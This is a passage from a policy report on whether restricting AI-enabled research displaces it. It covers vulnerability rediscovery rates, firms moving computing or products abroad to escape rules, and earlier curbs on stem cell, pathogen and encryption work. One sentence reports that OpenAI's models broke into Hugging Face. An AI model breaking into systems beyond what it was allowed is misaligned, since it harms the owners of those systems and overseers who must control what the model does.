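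These accounts are good evidence that λ has risen for flaws that AI tools can find, but they do not show by how much, or separate the effect of similar tools from the effect of more searching. Reports to the kernel team rose more than tenfold, which would produce more duplicates even if everyone used different tools. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of catalogued flaws fixed per kernel release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000, and that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 recently helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects. Some of the additional searching therefore uses models that American developers do not control.

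The closest thing to a duplicate rate for 2026 comes from Samba, a widely used file-sharing program. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security flaws are reported more than once. The 2017 study covers mostly serious flaws, so it is misleading to compare this estimate with its much lower rate of 12.7 percent. Herr and colleagues also quote figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes that reward people for finding flaws. Bugcrowd had duplicates for 16.9 percent of its most severe flaws, but for 28.1 and 25.8 percent of those in the next two categories, which is only a little below Samba's rough estimate.

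The half-life for Samba depends on how long each flaw stayed open to a second report, which Bagnall does not say. If the period was 30 days, a duplicate rate of one third means a half-life of about 51 days. If it was 90 days, the half-life is about five months. Both are far shorter than the 11.7 years from the RAND study, though most of the duplicates are probably easy flaws.

### Results that are harder to find again

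Software flaws are unusually easy to rediscover. Anyone can download an open-source project's code, search it with a cheap model and test a suspected flaw on a computer. Nobody has published comparable rediscovery rates for results that depend on rare data, laboratory work or very large computing budgets, but those requirements should slow rediscovery.

A team without the right patient records or measurements cannot repeat an analysis of them, however good its model is. Laboratory work is hard to repeat for a different reason: a model can suggest a dangerous experiment without establishing whether it works. In *HoF-Bench*, models with background notes on the code produced about four findings for every flaw they correctly identified. A programmer can check four findings quickly. If each check took six weeks in a laboratory, a team working on one at a time would need almost six months. Withholding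 an experiment's result may therefore delay other teams longer than withholding the idea for it.

Fewer teams can search for a result when the experiments need a lot of computing. If 1,000 groups can afford one experiment and only five can afford another, λ is 200 times lower for the second, provided that each group is equally likely to succeed. But the five may all be large AI developers working on the same problem, in which case each is much more likely to succeed than a typical group among the thousand. If the price of the experiment falls, more groups can run it and the result is less protected.

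Once another team finds a withheld scientific result, the damage may be harder to undo than with a software flaw, because a method for making a toxin keeps working, while a flaw stops being useful as people install the fix.

### The value of delay

Even a short delay helps if defenders can use it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page allows maintainers to hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that companies can test it and prepare to install it widely. The chance that someone else finds the flaw in those seven days is about 0.1 percent at the RAND study's yearly rate, or about 9 percent with a half-life of 51 days.

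A higher rediscovery rate is a reason to prepare faster, but the delay can still be useful. Bagnall notes that language models also make it easier to turn a published fix into an attack. Coordinated fixes can therefore protect users who would otherwise be exposed between the first announcement and their own update.

If only the newest models can find a result, the delay should last at least until other developers catch up. Schneier on Security puts any American lead at a few months and considers attempts at control futile. But the kernel team allows far less time than that for installing a fix, so for software flaws, a short lead does not imply that control is futile. A few months would help much less with a vaccine that takes years to develop.

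Withholding a result gives defenders time to prepare only if somebody tells them about the danger. If the developer withholds it from everyone, a malicious team that rediscovers the result will face unprepared defenders, and withholding can then cause more harm than publishing would have.

Suppose publishing a flaw would cause 1 unit of harm, because defenders would fix most systems quickly, while an attack on unprepared defenders would cause 10 units. If one in five teams that might rediscover the flaw would misuse it, rediscovery causes an expected 2 units of harm. Secrecy then causes more expected harm than publication once the chance of rediscovery exceeds 50 percent. That would take almost 12 years at the RAND study's yearly rate, but only 51 days under the faster assumption for Samba.

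Withholding a result is safer if the developer privately warns the people who can fix the flaw, because a later attack would then cause much less harm. If no defence exists, publication would help only attackers, so withholding the result would reduce expected harm even if others were likely to find it eventually.

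## Moving firms, computing and staff across borders

A company that finds the rules on its research too strict can also move some of its business to another country. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines regulatory arbitrage as firms relocating to avoid stricter rules, but companies can avoid them in less drastic ways, such as renting computers abroad or keeping a product out of one market.

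Moving abroad rarely gets anyone around a developer's own screening. A biologist in Boston whose questions Claude refuses gains nothing by asking them from Singapore, and would do better to switch models. Location matters when a government requires the screening or otherwise restricts the research. Governments have mostly left screening to developers so far, so the evidence on relocation comes from chip exports, token sales and product launches rather than from refused requests or withheld papers.

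### What can move

| What the company moves | Main costs | Rules it can escape | Rules that still apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headquarters | Legal and tax costs, new offices, staff who won't follow | Rules for companies based in the country | Rules for products sold there |
| Training or running models | Rent, and the risk of losing access | Limits on computing in the country or on importing chips | Rules that follow the company's headquarters or owner |
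| Products, by withholding them from a market | Lost sales | Rules for products sold in that market | Rules on research at home |
| Staff | Visas, new jobs, loss of the old employer's models and data | Rules on what researchers may do in the country | Screening by whoever hosts the models they use |

Moving a headquarters takes a long time and may achieve little. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines ways around the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The Act covers systems that companies sell or put into service in the EU, systems whose outputs people use there, and systems deployed by organisations based there. A European developer that moved to Dubai but kept its European customers would still have to comply.

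Computing is much easier to move. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an index that put the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip at $7.19 an hour in late November. At that price, running Anthropic's five automated alignment researchers on one chip each for 48 hours would cost about $1,700 in total. Training a large model on 10,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $155 million, but the developer would need to pay for chips at home too. The main disadvantage of going abroad is the risk that a government cuts off access.

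Automation makes moving staff less useful. A researcher who leaves a strict country keeps their knowledge but loses access to the old employer's unreleased models, which carry out most automated research. Some restrictions also apply regardless of where a person lives. The American order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 barred access for all foreign nationals, so a foreign researcher could not have escaped it by changing countries. There are no public figures on how many AI researchers have moved because of restrictions, but there is evidence from other fields, such as stem cell research.

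### A game between governments and companies

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, whose full argument appears in *AI regulation* (2025), describe regulatory arbitrage as a game with three main steps. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or extends its reach, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Companies that still find compliance too expensive can leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China when they rejected its censorship laws.

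Governments are less likely to regulate if they see little harm, if enforcement is expensive, or if the industry has captured the regulator. Companies tend to comply when evasion would cost more than compliance or when they fear tougher rules later. Whether a government then extends its reach depends on its technical ability and political will, because it may need sophisticated monitoring and help from other countries.

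A simple inequality describes the companies' choice. If nothing else matters to it, a company complies when:

*c* < *e* + *p*·*F*

Complying is cheaper than evading when it costs less than evasion plus the expected fine, which is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act can cost up to €400,000 for one system, while fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue. If compliance cost €400,000 and evasion cost nothing, a chance of just over 1.1 percent of a €35 million fine would make compliance cheaper. Most breaches carry a lower maximum fine, so the chance of a penalty usually has to be higher.

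A legal way around the rule brings *p* close to zero, so the company only has to compare the cost of complying with the cost of the workaround. Yew and colleagues focus on such workarounds, which obey the letter of a law but defeat its purpose, and call them "avoision". For instance, a company might have a person sign off on a system's advice so that the system no longer seems autonomous. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the AI Act, which was still new, and rely mostly on analogies, such as Japan's use of a scientific exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

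The AI Act also exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A laboratory that uses an automated research system only for its own science may therefore be able to stay in Europe without falling under the Act.

Many governments also compete for investment, and companies can play them off against each other. Lancieri and colleagues read the American executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to shift operations to the United States. That complicates the claim that strict screening drives work out of America. American developers largely chose their strict screening themselves, and they could loosen much of it without moving.

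### Chinese models trained in foreign data centres

The United States restricted exports of the best AI chips to China, and Chinese companies responded partly by renting such chips in other countries. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. But companies also have other reasons to put data centres in South-east Asia. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, writes that American and Chinese technology companies have pledged billions of dollars there because they want land, electricity and access to growing markets.

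The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if that company is located elsewhere. Chinese companies could still rent chips that others owned. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (November 12, 2026) reported that they were trying to rent more capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions.

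Within days, BIS (2026) announced a rule, effective November 19, to stop companies from avoiding the chip controls by using computing power remotely in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence for any data centre in the world that provides companies headquartered in China with more than a set amount of computing power (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is in China, so a Chinese company can't escape the rule by opening a subsidiary in Singapore.

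The rule requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies. It also puts pressure on other governments. Stan reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, so the full effect won't be visible before February 2027.

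Early reports suggest that losing foreign computing could cause long delays. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its foreign computing. Zhipu had hoped to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026, but the new restrictions could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. These forecasts come from unnamed people. On November 23, Zhipu partly worked around the delay by releasing GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size.

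The Chinese companies used foreign data centres to avoid a limit on hardware, so their case isn't evidence that safety rules drive laboratories abroad. But it shows that a laboratory can train models in another country while keeping its headquarters and staff at home. Moving the computing also doesn't change the developer's own safeguards, so using chips in Malaysia didn't make a Moonshot model any more or less likely to help with a dangerous request.

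If American chip controls slow Chinese developers, users whose requests American models refuse will find weaker replacements, which raises the break-even displacement rate. Strict screening may itself have slowed one of these developers rather than strengthening it. One of the people who spoke to The Business Times said that GLM-5.5 was late partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation.

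The rule would do much less to stop small automated research projects. Its threshold is 12 million units of a measure called aggregate TPP, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Anthropic's automated alignment researchers needed only about five chips at a time. Few other governments could copy the approach, because it depends on American control over chips in demand worldwide.

### Token offerings after July 2017

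The best statistical evidence on businesses moving after a change in enforcement comes from cryptocurrency. In an initial coin offering, a company raises money by selling digital tokens, usually online and to buyers in many countries. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in a report that the tokens from one such scheme, the DAO, were securities, so American securities law might apply to many other offerings.

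Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, counted monthly offerings in eight world regions from 2014 to 2021. They compared the change in Europe after July 2017 with the change elsewhere, allowing for each region's usual level and for worldwide booms and slumps. Europe gained 13.88 more offerings a month than the other regions did on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 27. Europe's count had not been rising relative to the other regions before then. They also repeated the calculation treating each of the other regions in turn as the affected one, and the largest result was 4.4, for Asia.

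The figure of 13.88 makes the shift look larger than it was. Before the report, Europe had 2.6 offerings a month and the average other region had about 0.5. Offerings outside Europe then grew more than fivefold. If Europe had grown at the same rate as the other regions, it would still have gained about 9 more a month than the average one. Europe's share of all offerings rose from 43 percent (109 of 254) to 50 percent (1,008 of 2,022). If Europe had kept its old share of the same total, about 140 of its offerings would have taken place elsewhere. But Sharma and colleagues also found a significant increase with methods that measure proportional growth.

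It is also unclear whether the additional offerings came from the United States. The same calculation for North America gave about +1.3, so its offerings did not fall behind the average of the other regions. They might have grown faster without the report, but a large move out of the region should have made them grow noticeably more slowly than offerings elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues say that other developments in the market could explain the timing, and that their data do not support strong causal claims.

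Even if the shift was real, it may have been mostly a change in where companies registered. The team assigned each offering to the country where the company was registered, when that was known, so an offering by Americans who registered a company in Switzerland would count as European. Excluding Switzerland, Britain, Estonia, Malta, Cyprus and Gibraltar lowers the estimate from 13.88 to 5.66. Some issuers may also have wanted clear rules more than lenient ones, since Switzerland's regulator gave early guidance on how it would classify tokens.

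Token offerings were extremely easy to move because an issuer needed only a registered company and a website. A large AI developer needs thousands of chips and a specialised workforce, but a small team that runs automated research on rented computers is more like a token issuer. Sharma and colleagues suggest that enforcement in one country may move risk elsewhere without reducing it. However, they counted offerings rather than fraud or investors' losses, so their study provides little evidence about whether total risk rose.

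### Products held back from Europe

Withholding a product from a market is cheaper than moving a company, and large developers have done it openly. The German broadcaster DW reports that in 2024 Apple delayed three AI features in the EU because of uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Around the same time, Meta withheld an advanced Llama model and blamed Europe's "unpredictable" regulation.

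In both cases, European users lost access and some may have turned to other models, but the companies did not move their research to places with weaker controls. A withheld product is therefore poor evidence that research has moved, though it shows that developers will give up sales in a rich market, at least for a time, when they dislike its rules.

*Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that such rules do serious indirect harm. ITIF says that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the Digital Markets Act, a year's work for 355 engineers, while Chinese rivals carry no comparable burden at home. That burden is real, but it comes from competition law, not safety law. ITIF also cites a RAND study that found Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3 to 13 percent in two months.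 That rise followed the release of DeepSeek's R1 and was largest in developing countries, so a cheap and capable new model explains it better than European regulation does.

### Laboratories that stayed

No AI laboratory is publicly known to have moved to another country because of safety rules. The nearest case is Bird, a Dutch company that makes communications software. Its chief executive, Robert Vis, named the AI Act as a reason for moving most operations out of the Netherlands, along with financing, pay, taxes and employment law, according to The Next Web's *Dutch unicorn Bird flees ‘overregulated’ Europe for ‘global hubs’* (2025). heise online's *Bird leaves EU* reports that Bird planned to keep a European office and continue paying Dutch taxes. The AI Act would still cover any AI system Bird sold to European customers.

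OpenAI's leaders have discussed leaving California because they were concerned that the state might block the company's conversion to a for-profit business, with $19 billion in funding at stake, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently asked California for stricter safety rules. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, the state's AI safety law, but asked legislators to strengthen it after its own models broke into Hugging Face. In October, Anthropic told the governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky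 AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company may support a rule because it already complies or because the rule would also bind its competitors, so these requests don't prove that the two would accept any rule. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that leading laboratories are trying to escape regulation.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence about the future, because no government has yet imposed research screening strict enough to make a large laboratory's departure worthwhile. Counting departures also misses companies that never open in a strict country. IO+'s *European tech exodus* describes how the Dutch co-founder of Remote, which helps firms manage international staff, set the company up in San Francisco in 2019 because of regulation in Europe. An AI start-up could avoid strict screening in the same way.

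### When strict rules spread

Strict rules can also spread to places that never adopted them. When the EU required USB-C chargers, Apple switched to them worldwide instead of making two kinds of phone. Scholars call this the Brussels effect, or the California effect when the strict rule comes from California. Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, takes five conditions for it from the legal scholar Anu Bradford:

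- The market is large enough that companies don't want to lose it.
- The government has the expertise and resources to enforce its rule.
- It wants strict standards.
- Companies cannot escape the rule by moving whatever it regulates.
- Making one version for everyone is cheaper than making a strict version and a lax one.

Josephson estimated the chance of a California effect at about 80 percent for rules on training data and for risk-based rules like the EU's, but only about 20 percent for rules that apply above a certain amount of training computation. These are one student's estimates from before most AI regulation existed, but the reasoning is useful. Developers choose training data early, so making two versions of a model with different data means paying for most of the training twice. With a computation threshold, a developer could save a copy of the model just before training reaches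 the threshold and sell that copy elsewhere.

For research screening, the first three conditions depend mainly on which government makes the rule. The EU and California both have large markets and a record of strict standards. Enforcement would be harder, because regulators would need experts who can tell whether a filter blocks dangerous virology without also blocking harmless virology.

The last condition depends on how the screening works. A request filter is separate software that a developer can switch on for some customers and off for others. Anthropic already does something similar with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. If Europe required a stricter biology filter, Anthropic could apply it to European accounts only. A rule that made developers remove dangerous material from the training data would be much more likely to spread, because a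 separate model for the rest of the world would be expensive. Refusals trained into a model fall in between, since a developer can retrain a copy for much less than a new model would cost.

Whether a company can avoid a screening rule by moving depends on what the rule regulates. Suppose the EU required every hosted model sold there to screen requests about dangerous viruses. An American developer could not avoid the rule by moving to Dubai, because the rule would still cover any hosted model it sold in the EU. Suppose instead that the EU required laboratories on its territory to screen AI-generated papers before publishing them. A company could avoid that rule by running the project from a subsidiary outside the EU, and Europeans could still read the paper online.

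Rules on products are especially hard to apply to research that developers do for their own use, because they may never sell the model that does it. A government could allow a company to sell its products only if it also screens its internal research, wherever that takes place. The American chip rule is similar in that it follows a company's ownership across borders. But the more burdensome such a condition is, the more likely developers are to withhold their products, as Apple and Meta did.

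Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the AI Act will have a strong Brussels effect, partly because of those delayed launches. They expect countries to keep control of what they consider strategic, such as computing and training data, and to cooperate only where they clearly benefit. Common standards would leave companies with less to gain from moving. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they also limit national sovereignty, leave less room to experiment with different rules and can require long negotiations.

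## What earlier restrictions on research and technology did

Researchers have measured the effects of a few earlier government restrictions on research and technology, using scientific papers, software products and crime records. None of this evidence covers refused AI requests or withheld AI-generated papers, so it can't show what share of AI research strict screening would displace. It does show how people respond when one place becomes stricter than others, and how hard it is to tell whether work moved or stopped.

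### American stem cell funding after 2001

In 1998, James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin became the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. The work was controversial because the cells came from embryos. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that he would limit federal funding for research on these cells to lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private, state or local money.

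Bush's stem cell policy limited federal funding but did not ban any research. In one sense it was generous, because the previous administration had invited grant applications but never awarded any grants. But scientists had hoped for more, and mouse cells had contaminated most of the cell lines approved for funding. A laboratory that took federal money for approved lines also had to keep its work on other lines physically separate.

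*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared stem cell research with RNA interference (RNAi), a method of switching off genes. Both fields took off in the United States in 1998 and seemed similarly important in 2001, but no new policy affected RNAi. The methods were also so different that scientists who gave up stem cell research were unlikely to switch to RNAi, which would have distorted the comparison.

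The team started with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNAi, and counted how often later papers cited them. It compared how American and foreign citations changed after 2001 in each field. For example, if citations to the stem cell papers doubled in the United States and quadrupled abroad, while citations to the RNAi papers tripled in the United States and quadrupled abroad, American growth would be half of foreign growth for stem cells and three quarters for RNAi. American stem cell research would then be at two thirds of the level expected from the RNAi comparison.

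After adjusting for each paper's age and the calendar year, Furman and colleagues estimated that American output was 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. The shortfall was 51 percent in 2001, 59 percent in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 taken by itself, it was no longer statistically significant.

The fall began surprisingly early. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so the August policy can hardly explain the drop in 2001. They attribute the drop to uncertainty around the 2000 presidential election, after which the new administration put stem cell grants on hold. Some scientists may well have held back, but losing half of a year's output is a large effect for a policy that nobody had announced, so something else may have widened the gap.

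The best-funded scientists recovered most fully. The average shortfall was 46 percent at most American institutions, which had recovered only in part by the end of the period. It was about 33 percent at the 25 leading American research universities, which had nearly caught up. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Several of its scientists kept separate laboratories for embryonic stem cell work. They avoided the restriction by changing their source of funding, without moving to another university or country.

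International collaboration also limited the decline. Papers by Americans alone fell the most, while papers they wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but showed no effect afterwards.

There is no clear sign that foreign laboratories took over the missing American work. Furman and colleagues found no significant rise in stem cell research relative to RNAi after 2001. They call this a worldwide estimate, but they counted the American shortfall separately, so it in effect describes the rest of the world. They could have missed a modest rise abroad, but much of the missing work of 2001 to 2003 may not have been done at the time.

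### A second count with a different answer

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* that the policy had no significant effect on total American output. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. American scientists accounted for 34 percent of them, the same as their share of RNAi papers and slightly more than their 29 percent share of papers on other stem cells from the same years.

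Most of the disagreement probably comes from timing. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers, or about 2 percent, appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, which include the years when Furman and colleagues found the largest fall. If Americans wrote a third of those 42 papers and would have written twice as many without the policy, their share for the whole period would have been only about half a percentage point higher without it. Vakili and colleagues also found that American research lagged in the early 2000s, but the lag isn't visible in their totals because so many papers came later.

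Vakili and colleagues also counted only research on the cells themselves, while Furman and colleagues measured the early discoveries' influence on biology more broadly. The 16 stem cell papers that Furman's team tracked each received about 32 citations a year, or roughly 500 a year in total. Even allowing for papers that cited several of the 16, many of the citing papers were probably reviews or studies of other cells.

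The result also depends on the comparison group. When Furman and colleagues used research on other stem cells instead of RNAi, the American shortfall was significant only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because scientists could easily switch from human embryonic cells to mouse or adult cells. But switching would have raised American output on other stem cells and made the shortfall look larger. A more likely explanation for the weaker result is that American research on other stem cells was declining too, perhaps because the dispute discouraged the whole field.

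Both teams built on Levine's country-by-country comparison of citations to the founding papers of the two fields. Furman and colleagues report that their raw counts agree with Levine's. But counts of papers don't show how many stem cell scientists left the United States or wanted to.

Vakili and colleagues give two reasons why American research held up. One is state funding, which reached $250 million in 2007. From about that year, output rose sharply in states that had started funding research early and fell in those that never did. California alone accounted for 30 percent of publications. But state money can't have started the recovery, which Furman and colleagues date to 2004, because the first state grants for research projects came in December 2005. The states that chose to fund research also tended to be strong in biology already.

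The other reason is collaboration with countries that allowed the research. In embryonic stem cell research, Americans worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. Vakili and colleagues suggest that such partnerships were a hedge against the restrictions at home. But permissive countries also published 4.9 times as many embryonic stem cell papers as restrictive ones, compared with about 1.5 times in the other fields, so Americans may simply have found partners where the research was going on.

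### Countries that restricted the research itself

Ten countries, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy, had stricter rules on human embryonic stem cell research than the United States. Vakili and colleagues write that such countries typically made this research illegal but allowed work on other stem cells. From 1999 to 2010, these ten countries produced 28 percent of papers on other stem cells but only 11 percent of papers on embryonic ones. Thirty-four permissive countries produced 43 percent of papers on other stem cells and 54 percent of papers on embryonic ones.

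If one group of countries stops doing research, every other group's share rises, even if none of them does more. The apparent move of work from restrictive countries to permissive ones may therefore reflect only a decline in the restrictive countries, although Vakili and colleagues conclude that restrictions may drive research to places with fewer of them.

Suppose that without restrictions, scientists would have written 100 papers on embryonic stem cells, 28 of them in the restrictive countries, which is those countries' share of papers on other stem cells. If the rules stop 19 of those 28 papers and nobody replaces them, scientists elsewhere still write 72, and the total falls to 81.

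| Group of countries | Share of papers on other stem cells | Expected share of embryonic papers if the stopped work simply disappears | Actual share of embryonic papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 29% | 36% | 34% |
| Permissive countries | 43% | 53% | 54% |
| Restrictive countries | 28% | 11% | 11% |

If the displacement rate is assumed to be zero, the calculated shares are within two percentage points of the real ones. The data also fit a rate of 100 percent, in which case permissive countries would have had a smaller share if other countries had not restricted the work. The shares can't be used to distinguish the two cases, because nobody knows how many papers the world would have produced without restrictions. The same problem affects claims that use a developer's loss of market share as evidence that AI work has moved.

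Vakili and colleagues do cite some evidence that research moved to other countries. A 2014 study by Moon and Cho looked separately at the creation of new cell lines, which the American policy had specifically excluded from federal funding. It found that after 2001 American scientists did relatively less of this work and scientists in permissive countries did relatively more, especially from 2002 to 2005. In a separate study, people working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil told Dominique McMahon that American reluctance had given them a real chance in the field. Some of the research they then did may have been work that Americans would not have done even without the restrictions.

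### Access to dangerous pathogens

After someone mailed anthrax spores in the United States in 2001, killing five people, Congress tightened access to a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories had to register, and everyone with access had to pass a security check. The laws barred some people, including anyone with a serious criminal conviction.

In 2010 Dias and colleagues studied how these rules affected research on anthrax and the Ebola virus, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unlisted bacterium, as a comparison. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) reports that the number of research papers on the two listed pathogens rose markedly after 2002, but so did funding, and each paper cost much more.

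| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Costs also rose for the unlisted bacterium, so the additional increase was about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Morse argues that the rules can't account for all of this increase, because the study left out the kind of research being funded and the rising price of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. The sudden growth in funding may also have reduced papers per dollar if much of the money went into new facilities or long projects. Morse is not neutral, since he works for the agency that enforces many of the rules and co-chaired the committee that designed their predecessor. But his objections are sound,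 and Dias and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their data.

Some work stopped under the rules. More than one prominent scientist publicly gave up research on the listed pathogens, and some curators reportedly destroyed their collections rather than register them. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, over 20 percent of researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. International collaboration declined in anthrax research but not in Ebola research. But new scientists entered the field, though many did not stay, and more institutions took part than before.

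As Morse describes it, the study did not measure whether research moved to laboratories abroad, so it gives no displacement rate. It does show that a restricted field can grow if someone pays the extra cost. The rules are more like a trusted-access programme than a screen that refuses everyone, because they let vetted people continue.

It is harder to tell whether the rules made anyone safer. Laboratories reported no thefts of listed agents between 2004 and 2010, but Morse gives no comparable figure for the years before the rules.

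### Encryption export controls

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and each additional bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so companies such as Netscape and Microsoft sold foreigners browsers with 40-bit keys, while foreign rivals offered 128-bit keys.

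*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries in May 1999, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong methods. On average, foreign products were about as good as American ones.

Without a comparison, it is unclear whether an increase of 23 percent in 17 months was fast. The internet was increasing demand for encryption everywhere. The earlier survey had found 963 American products, and Hoffman and colleagues did not update that number. If it too had grown by 23 percent, the foreign share would not have changed. The foreign count also depends on how thorough the search is. For example, five of Mexico's six products came from a single company the team had newly discovered. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed campaign group,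 paid for part of the research.

Individual companies provide better evidence that the controls moved business abroad. Germany's Brokat sold software that added 128-bit encryption to American browsers with weak encryption. A committee advising the US government reported in 1998 that Brokat had won half of the European market for internet banking software, although encryption brought in 10 percent or less of its revenue. The restriction had given Brokat a way into a much larger business. Refusing harmless AI requests could create indirect risk in the same way, by giving less restricted developers a similar opening. Other foreign companies used the controls in their advertising. Estonia's Cybernetica promised customers that its products had no "political" limits on key length.

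Hoffman and colleagues report that the American companies PGP, RSA and Sun got around the rules by buying foreign expertise and leaving it abroad, so that they could ship products from countries with looser controls. But the researchers did not think the United States was losing the technology, because other countries already had the expertise. When the American government asked for designs for its next encryption standard, 10 of the 15 came from abroad. Foreign companies would therefore have made many of the 805 products even without the controls.

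The US government simplified its export rules for encryption in January 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), it still reviewed products before sale and kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and military organisations. It now checked the buyers that worried it most, rather than restricting sales to nearly all foreigners.

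### Measuring whether crime moves

Criminologists have studied displacement much longer than anyone has studied it in AI, and they have a method for telling it apart from the opposite effect, in which a measure also reduces crime nearby. As Guerette describes, they count crimes before and after the measure in three areas: the area where it applies, a buffer area where crime might move, and a control area that shows what would have happened without it.

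Comparison with a control area can change the conclusion about whether crime moved. Suppose that after a police operation, crimes fall from 400 to 240 in the target area, stay at 300 in the buffer area, and fall from 1,000 to 900 in the control area. Without the operation, crimes in the target and buffer areas should also have fallen by 10 percent, to 360 and 270. The target area therefore had 120 fewer crimes than expected, and the buffer area had 30 more. If those 30 came from the target area, a quarter of the crime prevented there moved to the buffer area, even though the buffer area's total did not change.

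The weighted displacement quotient expresses this as one number:

quotient = (*B₁*/*C₁* − *B₀*/*C₀*) / (*A₁*/*C₁* − *A₀*/*C₀*)

Here *A*, *B* and *C* are the crimes in the target, buffer and control areas, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after. When a measure works in the target area, a negative quotient means displacement and a positive one means that benefits spread. A quotient below −1 means that displacement outweighed the gain. In the example, the quotient is −0.25. It would have been +0.25 if crimes in the buffer area had fallen to 240, 30 fewer than expected.

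The method fails if the measure also affects the control area. When benefits spread there, crime seems to be falling regardless of the measure, so researchers underestimate its effect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes one remedy, which is to draw two rings around the target and use the inner one as the buffer and the outer one as the control.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit, such as tighter security at cash machines. Many of the evaluations tested for several kinds of movement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the results by type:

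| What could change | Number of tests | Found displacement | Found benefits spreading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

In the four categories other than place, 28 percent of tests found displacement and 17 percent found benefits spreading. The two appear equally common overall only because almost half of the tests concerned place. Switching to another AI model is more like choosing a new target or method than like travelling to another neighbourhood, so the overall figures probably understate how common displacement would be with AI.

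The 26 percent is the share of tests that found some displacement, not the share of crime that moved. Guerette and Bowers had usable data on the amount of displacement from only 13 of the studies, and in those it was on average smaller than the reduction in the target area. The counts are also uncertain, because reviewers recorded evidence "consistent with" displacement, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, and did not need proof that the same offenders had moved.

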